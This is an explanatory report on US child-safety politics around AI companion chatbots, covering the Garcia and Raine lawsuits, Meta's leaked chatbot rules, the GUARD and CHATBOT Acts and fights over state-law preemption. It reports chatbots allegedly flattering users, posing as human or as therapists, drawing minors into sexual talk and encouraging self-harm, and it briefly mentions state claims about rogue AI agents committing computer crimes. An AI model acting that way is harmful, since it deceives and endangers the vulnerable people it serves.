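# Child safety and AI companion chatbots as common ground between AI safety advocates and Republicans

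## How chatbots and children became a Republican concern in 2025

In 2025, child-safety groups (the parents' groups, family-policy institutes and children's charities that campaign against online harm to minors) found forceful Republican allies in the US Congress on chatbots. AI safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it, have argued ever since about whether to join them. The hope is that support won on child safety will turn into support for rules on catastrophic risk.

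### How AI companions work

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a lasting personal or emotional relationship with its user. It runs on a language model, a program that generates text from patterns in the text it was trained on. Most of the simulated relationship comes from what the company adds to the model, such as a persona and memory. A persona is a written description of a character, with a name, a manner and perhaps a shared history with the user. The software gives this description to the model along with the conversation so that the replies stay in character. The software also stores what the user has confided and gives it to the model later, so the chatbot can ask with concern about a quarrel at school days after the user mentioned it.

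Chatbots learn to flatter during training, because developers adjust them towards replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This tendency is usually called sycophancy. A company that depends on subscriptions or user data also has a reason to keep conversations going. Unlike a human friend, a companion chatbot need not tire, disagree or end the conversation.

Lawyers for families suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built their case on a combination of features that they said foster dependency and can replace human relationships. Their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists stored personal details, human-like shows of empathy, sycophancy, pressure to keep chatting and round-the-clock availability. The mechanism is plausible, but this is one side's argument, and even the Democratic senator Ed Markey (2025), who wanted Meta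 to bar minors from its chatbots, wrote of "limited evidence" about the effect on younger users.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, sued the company behind the companion service Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the technology. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told senators that her son's chatbot engaged him in sexual role play and posed as both a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person who could help. The company had marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. Garcia also said she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because the company claimed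 they were trade secrets.

She argued mainly that the chatbot was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for the harm its defective product causes, even without proof of carelessness. The argument focuses on the chatbot's design rather than any single message, which matters because American law strongly protects speech and courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products.

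On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway largely denied Character Technologies' request to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed the claims against Google to proceed. At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not determine why Sewell died.

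In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the judge was plainly wrong on speech, since speech is words strung together. He also thought her distinction between the app and its content was illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. Goldman's second argument is strongest for sycophancy, a design choice that exists only in the words the user reads. It is weaker for a missing age check or a failure to alert parents.

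No higher court will decide the matter in this case, because Garcia settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed she had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The court dismissed the suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that none of the filings disclosed the terms. By then Character.AI had changed its service. It announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November.

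### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid the previous September. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines allege that the chatbot came to encourage his self-harm and even to instruct him. ChatGPT is a general assistant that OpenAI does not sell as a companion. The suit therefore extended the charge from a specialised app to the world's most popular chatbot, on the argument that memory, warmth and flattery can turn an assistant into a companion without anyone choosing a persona.

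The Raines also rely on strict product liability, claiming that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service, so product law does not apply to it. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal.

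Other plaintiffs asked the court to coordinate the ChatGPT suits, including the Raine case, under one judge. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. On 3 February 2026 the court granted it for twelve cases and halted them until a coordinating judge could take over. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report from the small local outlet Focal News.

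Most of the people in the early cases were adults, but Congress took up the cases that concerned children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes the plaintiffs' own tally of the first eight cases, which included five wrongful-death claims, two of them over minors. The other three who died were 23, 26 and 48.

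State officials have since joined in. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits on 14 October. Only one of these nine officials, Arizona's, is a Democrat. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main claim in the October suits is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by assuring them that its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

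But the same complaints go well beyond child safety. The states object to hurried safety testing and to an unkept promise of more computing power for safety research. They also raise the danger of "rogue" AI agents committing computer crimes, and cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. AI safety advocates have long held these worries, and here a mostly Republican group of officials raises them in the same documents as the harm to teenagers. This is what one would expect if concern about child safety led officials to take up other AI risks, but it is weak evidence, because the admissions were fresh news and might have drawn the attorneys general in without the child-safety claims.

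### Meta's chatbot rules and Hawley's investigation

On 14 August 2025, two weeks before the Raines sued, Reuters published the contents of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also let a chatbot describe a child's attractiveness, but barred it from calling a child under 13 sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the trade site PPC Land.

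Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. AFP's *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's policies "prohibit content that sexualizes children". Because Meta had confirmed the document, senators could cite its rules as fact, while the claims in the Garcia and Raine lawsuits were still allegations. The rules did not show how often Meta's chatbots had held such conversations with minors.

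Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation the next day. Writing to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version of the standards by 19 September. He also asked for:

- a list of the products they governed, and the manuals for enforcing them
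- safety reviews and incident logs that mentioned minors
- what Meta had told regulators and Congress about minors' safety
- records of who had decided to change the rules, when and why

Dawn's *US senator launches probe into Meta's AI policies* (2025) reported that Democrats were alarmed as well. Senator Brian Schatz's office (2025) released a letter asking Meta to commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children. Markey had first asked the company in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and he wrote to remind Zuckerberg of this in September 2025.

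On 18 September Hawley widened the probe to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap. In his second, more technical letter to Meta, Hawley (2025) asked which design features were meant to lengthen sessions and how the company had weighed them against the risk to children. He also asked for the average hours that under-18s spent on the service, with night hours counted separately, and the number of users who entered a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within an hour. He wrote that more than seventy percent of American children were using AI chatbots, but gave no source.

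Some of the answers came out in January 2026, when internal Meta papers became public through a child safety lawsuit brought by New Mexico's attorney general. Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to the papers described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In March a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, though the verdict concerned the safety of its platforms in general, not chatbots specifically (Fortune, 2026). Hawley's own inquiry has meanwhile widened. In a letter of 16 July 2026, he told Zuckerberg that the subcommittee was investigating whether Meta's executives had misled Congress about business in China as well as harm to children (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2026).

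### The hearing of 16 September 2025

Hawley chaired the hearing, with Dick Durbin of Illinois as the senior Democrat. Three parents testified: Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother who used the name Jane Doe. *ICYMI* (2025), published by Hawley's office, quotes Doe as saying that within months of downloading Character.AI her son changed from a happy, social teenager into someone she hardly recognised, with daily panic attacks, self-harm and violent thoughts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's charity, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also testified. Zuckerberg had declined an invitation.

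Garcia first asked the senators to protect state product liability and consumer protection law. She shared this interest with AI safety advocates, many of whom had spent the summer opposing preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. She also asked for a ban on "romantic or sensual" chatbot output to children, age checks, safety testing, crisis protocols, and parents' access to their children's data. She wanted Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI, and to continue its investigations. None of her requests dealt with catastrophic risk, though safety testing came closest.

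Hawley closed by saying that the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury". Durbin, a Democrat, joined him in introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, announced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

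By then, the companies had started announcing safety measures. OpenAI promised in August to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, and in September it announced parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages, according to The Washington Times (2025). Meta also announced parental controls. But as of late October, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Character.AI and xAI's Grok still accepted users as young as 13.

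### Why Republicans took the lead

Chatbots and children became a Republican concern in 2025 partly because Republicans held the Senate majority, which let them call hearings and open investigations. Democrats such as Markey had raised the same concern earlier.

The Republicans who used that power had also spent years making the argument about social media. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been promoting the Kids Online Safety Act with Blumenthal since 2022. A week before Hawley's hearing, she chaired one on whistleblowers' claims that Meta had buried research into child safety, which Hawley attended (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2025). Outside Congress, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative family-policy research group, had been urging states since 2022 to require age checks and parental consent on social media. They all saw chatbots as a new product from familiar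 companies. In his September letter, Hawley accused the industry of following the "same playbook" it had used for social media, putting engagement above children's safety.

Hawley explains his concern first by the companies' motives. He told the conservative Daily Signal that technology firms are "using our kids as guinea pigs" (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Demands Documents From Zuckerberg*). When he announced the GUARD Act, he said the Senate chamber should carry a sign reading "Bought and paid for by Big Tech", because almost nothing the companies object to gets a vote there. He also says that talking with parents whose children came to harm after using chatbots persuaded him that Congress has to regulate AI.

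Hawley's political ambition may also play a part. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* describes him as a potential 2028 presidential contender who is breaking with other Republicans while the White House favours light regulation. He said Congress first needs to pass a law to stop chatbots from targeting minors, and doubted that lawmakers could agree on anything if they could not agree on that. He also discussed workers' interests and electricity bills near data centres. Axios' account of his remarks does not mention catastrophic risk.

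## The GUARD Act: what it would do and how it changed

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062), short for the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, on 28 October 2025. It would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, make companies check users' ages, and create new federal crimes. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text and reported the new version to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. The new version exempts most chatbots from the age checks but more than doubles the maximum fines. Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking site, has both versions.

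### What each version would require

Both versions of the bill define a chatbot as any service that takes open-ended input and generates replies its maker has not fully written in advance. A tool is exempt only if it gives limited replies and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. A bot that only tracks parcels would probably be exempt.

The bill as introduced would have required every user of any such chatbot to open an account and pass age verification, which takes more than the user's own statement of their age. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts and unlock each one only after verifying its owner's age. The reported version keeps these requirements only for AI companions.

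A great deal therefore depends on what counts as an AI companion. The first definition covered a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, companionship, therapy or other emotional interaction. Nearly every modern chatbot meets the first condition, so the test was really about design. The new definition is about behaviour. The chatbot must act "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", and it must also do at least one of the following:

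- show persistent affection or attachment towards the user
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"
- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

Companies would have to shut minors out of AI companions under either version. The committee also changed the disclosure duties and the offences, which apply to all chatbots:

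| | Introduced, October 2025 | Reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual-content offence | The chatbot poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or describes or shows it to them erotically |
| Self-harm and violence offence | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces it, whatever the user's age | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
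| Who can commit the offences | Anyone who designs, develops or offers the chatbot | Anyone who offers it to the public |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions would bar chatbots from claiming to be human or a licensed professional, as Garcia said her son's chatbot had done. Every chatbot would also have to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

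A company commits one of the offences only if it acts "knowing or with reckless disregard". Roughly, it must either know what its chatbot does, or be aware of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. The penalty is a fine, with no prison term. The committee limited the self-harm offence to minors, so that offence would no longer cover cases like those of the adults in the early ChatGPT suits.

The US Attorney General could also sue companies that break the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures or minors' access, for up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could sue too, but only for a court order to stop the violation.

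The two versions treat state laws identically. States could keep enforcing any law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal one. The GUARD Act would set a minimum that states could exceed, which suits opponents of preemption. The clause does not settle what happens to weaker state laws, but companies would still have to obey the federal ban even if a state let parents consent to an AI companion.

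### Three chatbots under both versions

Suppose a chatbot plays a loyal friend from a fantasy story and remembers what the user confides. Both versions of the bill would classify it as an AI companion and bar minors from using it, because its makers designed it for companionship and it keeps up a fictional persona while simulating a relationship. A museum's talking Abraham Lincoln is harder to classify under the new text, because it has a persona but hardly simulates a relationship by answering visitors' questions about the Civil War.

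The rewrite affects homework helpers most. Most run on general models and can discuss almost anything, so they would not qualify for the narrow-purpose exemption. Under the first version, a pupil would have needed an account and an age check before asking about fractions. The pupil could then have used the helper, unless its friendly manner made it a companion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that a company in any doubt would find it safest to block the pupil. Under the reported version, the helper would not need an age check but would still have to make the disclosures. It might still count as a companion if it has a name and a personality and consoles pupils who are upset about their marks.

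General assistants are the hardest to classify. If a 15-year-old told one that she had no friends and it answered warmly, the company would have had to check her age under the first version regardless, but it could have argued that the assistant was not a companion because it was designed for work and study. That argument is weaker now. The assistant has plainly engaged with an emotional disclosure, so its status depends on whether it also simulated "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". If "sustained" applies to the whole phrase, one kind answer is not enough, though months of such conversations might be. If it applies only to the relationship, a single exchange might be enough.

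On this point the narrower bill could reach further than the original. The doubt matters for ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case. A company could respond by checking every user's age, or by making the assistant less warm towards users whose age it had not checked. The second option might leave a distressed teenager with a curt referral. The self-harm offence would apply to ChatGPT however the doubt is resolved.

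### Sponsors, votes and status

The bill began with six sponsors and had seven Republican and thirteen Democratic sponsors by the time the committee reported it. Besides Hawley, the Republicans are Marsha Blackburn, Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford, Mike Lee and Pete Ricketts. Supporters outside Congress include the National Parents Union, the conservative Family Research Council and the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), a release from Hawley's office.

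On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0, with bereaved parents in the room. Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". He demanded an immediate floor vote from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and threatened to force one if necessary. K-12 Dive reported that members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623, on the day of the committee vote.

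The Senate had not held the floor vote by late June, and public reports show no vote by early December. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that senators hoped to pass child-safety measures in the annual defence bill before the session ended. An amendment to that bill already contained a different measure by Hawley and Durbin, which would let more victims of online abuse sue platforms. Mollenkamp does not mention the GUARD Act. If Congress does not pass the GUARD Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

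### Objections and replies

Free speech is the main legal objection. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, predicts that the ban would struggle in court because it restricts a wide range of speech based on its content. Courts generally uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling public interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. To address the first test, the sponsors stated in the bill's findings that protecting children from these products is "a compelling governmental interest". The revised bill helps with the second test because it no longer requires an age check for every chatbot. It also adds a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

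Supporters of age checks can also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas age-verification law. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, cited it in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* while promoting a separate bill on pornography sites. But the decision gives the GUARD Act only partial support, because the Texas law concerned pornography, while a companion chatbot can discuss anything, and much of what it produces would be lawful for a minor to read. The courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

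The privacy objection concerns adults as much as children, because a company cannot identify minors without checking everyone. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that companies would store sensitive data in "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals". EFF argued that the original bill's periodic rechecks would force companies to keep people's documents or collect them again, and that people who need anonymity, such as dissidents and abuse survivors, would stay away.

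Under the bill's safeguards, companies could collect only the data they need, would have to encrypt it when sending it, and could not sell or share it. The reported version also accepts age information from a bank, an app store or a device's operating system, so a companion service might learn that a user is an adult without seeing a passport. EFF replies that these methods still depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack current identity documents or an account at a major bank.

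Age checks may also fail to keep teenagers out. ITIF says that many methods are easy to get around, while more accurate ones, such as identity documents, carry greater privacy risks. The sponsors anticipated some workarounds, so the bill does not accept a typed birth date alone or let a company assume that someone is an adult because they share a device or internet connection with one. It also requires companies to recheck accounts periodically. These rules would not reliably stop a teenager who picks up a parent's unlocked phone, and stricter checks would help but increase the privacy risks.

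Critics also fear that children would lose useful tools. ITIF lists tutoring, coaching and social skills practice among the benefits of AI companions, and objects that parents could not consent to their children using them. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. ITIF reports Hawley's reply that the bill does not ban children from chatbots. Under the reported version, this is true of chatbots that are clearly outside the definition of a companion, but it does not answer the objection about companions.

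The sponsors' case for banning AI companions for minors rests on the claim that the simulated relationship itself is harmful. At the bill's launch, Hawley said that chatbots win children over with "fake empathy" and called for "bright-line rules", according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). If the relationship is harmful, a parent's permission does not make it safe. But if the harm comes from particular failures, such as sexual talk or encouragement of suicide, a ban on all companions is broader than necessary, because the bill's separate offences already address those failures.

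### The rival CHATBOT Act

Two days before the Judiciary Committee voted, Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced a bill that The Daily Signal called an alternative. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026; S. 4407) would leave the decision to parents. It would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account and require a parent's consent for teenagers. With a family account, parents could limit their child's hours, turn off notifications, control how much the chatbot remembers and read full records of its conversations. Garcia had asked senators for this kind of access. The strictest settings would apply by default, and companies could not use minors' personal data to target ads at them.

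The CHATBOT Act would clearly cover a general assistant like ChatGPT, which the GUARD Act may not treat as a companion. But it would cover only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. Meta could argue that this excludes the chatbots in Instagram and WhatsApp, even though Meta's internal rules did much to start the debate. The bill also exempts educational products, so the homework helper is an easier case.

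The duties would apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when a reasonable person in its position would have known. Companies would not have to verify every user's age, but the Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the standard is vague enough to encourage them to collect more data anyway. EFF opposes this bill too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to a single federal scheme for how teenagers get access to AI. ITIF's preferences are closer to Cruz's approach. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours parental controls and targeted safeguards over age verification and bans.

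The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August 2026. According to Cruz's summary, companies would now also have to make reasonable efforts to keep minors from getting obscene material or help in attempting suicide. They would have to direct suicidal children to crisis services and alert the parents if the child has a family account. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists conservative supporters such as Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm and the American Principles Project. It also lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which also campaign for rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

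### What the GUARD Act does not touch

Neither version of the GUARD Act would require developers of frontier AI to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents or limit what they build. A company that ignored signs that its chatbot was drawing minors into sexual talk could face a charge of recklessness. This gives companies a reason to test for that behavior, but not to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

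The committee also narrowed the Attorney General's power to make rules under the bill. The first version allowed any regulations needed to carry it out. The reported version forbids regulations on "the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI beyond the bill's own duties and offences. Those duties and offences apply only to chatbots that a company offers to the public, so a developer could train a far more powerful model and use it internally without the GUARD Act applying to it.

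## Working together on state AI laws and elections

### Why both camps defend state laws

The GUARD Act would not regulate frontier AI, and Congress has passed no law that does. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal testing of the most capable models before release is voluntary, so most of the binding rules come from the states. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was the first major AI developer to endorse the Illinois act, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

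Child-safety groups, like AI safety advocates, depend on the states. While Congress argued, they helped pass dozens of state laws on children's online safety. A federal provision that overrode state AI laws in general would threaten both child-safety and AI safety laws, so the two groups can both oppose it without agreeing on which dangers of AI matter most.

At first, in the summer of 2025, child-safety groups were defending laws already in force, while AI safety advocates were mostly defending the states' freedom to act later. The governors of New York and Illinois had not yet signed their states' frontier AI laws.

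### The moratorium fight of 2025

In June 2025 Senate Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a version that would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband money. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its contents concern the budget. The Senate's parliamentarian had accepted that the moratorium met this requirement, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

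Marsha Blackburn objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, that shortened it from ten years to five. Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* reports that the compromise also exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, the use of a person's likeness without consent, and deceptive practices.

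On Monday 30 June, more than 130 organisations asked Senate leaders to strike the moratorium anyway. Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list. The Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. The civil-rights group NAACP, Greenpeace USA, a teachers' union and several musicians' organisations also signed.

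The groups objected mainly to a condition in the exemptions, under which an exempted law still could not place an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. States had written many of these laws to address problems that algorithms created, so the laws burden such systems by design, and the groups expected companies to challenge nearly all of them in court. The letter dealt with children, artists and consumers. It did not raise catastrophic risk, although that is the main concern of some signatories.

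Blackburn withdrew from the deal that night. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* quotes her saying the language did too little for "kids, creators and conservatives". She wanted Congress to first pass protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give online platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to young users. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium.

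Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise by then, so senators who would have accepted it, including Cruz, had little reason to join the losing side. He told reporters that it could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. If he was right, her reasons for withholding that support explain more of the result than the other 98 votes do.

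Senator Marsha Blackburn listed children first among her concerns, but she also had to consider Nashville's music industry. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry championed, restricts AI copies of an artist's voice, and the 130 groups had warned that the compromise would probably not save it. Other opponents had little to do with children or music. Inside Privacy reports that the proposal was opposed by 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, who had their own powers to protect. Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Much of Trump's base seems to have seen the moratorium as a favour to Big Tech.

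Child safety probably explains much of Blackburn's change of mind and a smaller part of the wider revolt. AI safety advocates helped organise that revolt, which left states able to pass the frontier AI laws that followed. But they won without having to persuade the Senate of anything about catastrophic risk.

### The carve-out

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and Republican leaders again dropped it. The White House then prepared an executive order. On 5 December 2025 a group of child-safety organisations asked Trump not to sign it, in a letter printed in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). They warned that blocking state laws before Congress had passed strong federal ones would leave children unprotected, and they cited the institute's poll, in which Americans opposed preemption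 three to one. Encode AI signed this letter too.

Trump signed the order on 11 December. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered "onerous". It also called for a single national standard in federal law. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's summary, *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, quotes the areas that this standard would leave to the states, starting with "child safety protections".

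In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the exception behind that promise limits only what the administration may recommend to Congress. The order has no matching exception for the task force's lawsuits or the Commerce Department's list, so the government could still sue over a state law on children and chatbots, though doing so would look bad.

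In *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, Lennett (2026) interprets the carve-out as a concession to lawmakers who would not compromise on child safety. The carve-out could also divide the alliance, because child-safety groups would have much less reason to fight preemption if state child-safety laws were secure. AI safety advocates would then have to defend the frontier AI laws without those groups.

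Some state AI bills cover both child protection and wider public safety. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate opposing one that would have made AI developers publish plans for both. It did so despite the order's favorable language about children. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers then told Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about federal interference. The White House's proposals to Congress, published in March, would let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws, including those that protect children. That description fits an ordinary child-abuse statute much better than a law written for chatbots.

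The carve-out did not end the cooperation either. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* describes a later campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation against a preemption clause in the proposed Great American AI Act. Child-safety advocates appeared at its press conference with union leaders and civil-rights campaigners, and state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the clause.

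### The trade of June 2026

In her statement of 30 June 2025, Blackburn had said that Congress could preempt state AI laws only after it had protected children. Her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026 combined KOSA, the GUARD Act and a duty of care for chatbot developers with preemption of those laws. It also included a federal programme to test advanced AI for severe risks and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their voice and likeness.

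By June she was negotiating a smaller package with the White House. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that the administration would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in return for preempting some state AI laws. Her office said this would not be "blanket" preemption.

White House officials gave child-safety groups a broader account. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* that they presented five points: one on KOSA, two on preemption and two on app stores and app developers. The preemption points went well beyond state laws that conflicted with the new federal ones to cover every state protection for children on social media, such as age checks and parental consent, and the states' own versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official told Mitchell that the meeting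 was preliminary and that the administration had taken no position on these ideas.

On those terms, child-safety groups would have given up many of their own state laws, as well as the ones AI safety advocates cared about. Some were still interested. They largely trusted Blackburn, and several pressed for the package to include the GUARD Act and age checks on pornography sites. Blackburn had her own reasons to want a deal. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan points out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that a legislative victory or Trump's endorsement would have helped her there.

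Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies set the clearest condition, telling Mitchell that preemption must cover no more than the federal protections that come with it. He expected to oppose the broad version that some people in the White House wanted. Another advocate was alarmed by reports that Meta had dropped its opposition to the package. Meta stood to gain from preemption, and the app-store provisions might have moved some of its liability to Apple and Google. A mother who had lost her child to suicide said it was "devastating" that the White House had not included bereaved parents in its talks. She wanted a strong bill that left the states free to act.

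Some supporters of preemption also rejected the trade. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, called it a "Pyrrhic victory", arguing that KOSA would take away some of Americans' freedom to speak online.

Cochrane's condition happens to protect state frontier AI laws. KOSA has no rules on dangerous capabilities, so under his test it could not justify overriding state laws that do have them. But the child-safety groups' reported complaints were mostly about losing laws that protect children. Nobody in these accounts offered to preempt only frontier AI laws and leave every state child-safety law alone, an offer that would have tested the alliance much harder.

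AI safety advocates would also accept federal preemption of state AI laws on certain terms. When Anthropic (2026) explained its first donation to a campaign group for AI regulation, it opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". A federal law with strict rules for frontier AI might satisfy that condition and still override state laws on chatbots.

### How the trade stalled

Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* gives three reasons the negotiations were hard: child-safety groups were uneasy about preemption, White House officials disagreed about how far it should go, and the House and Senate wanted different protections for children.

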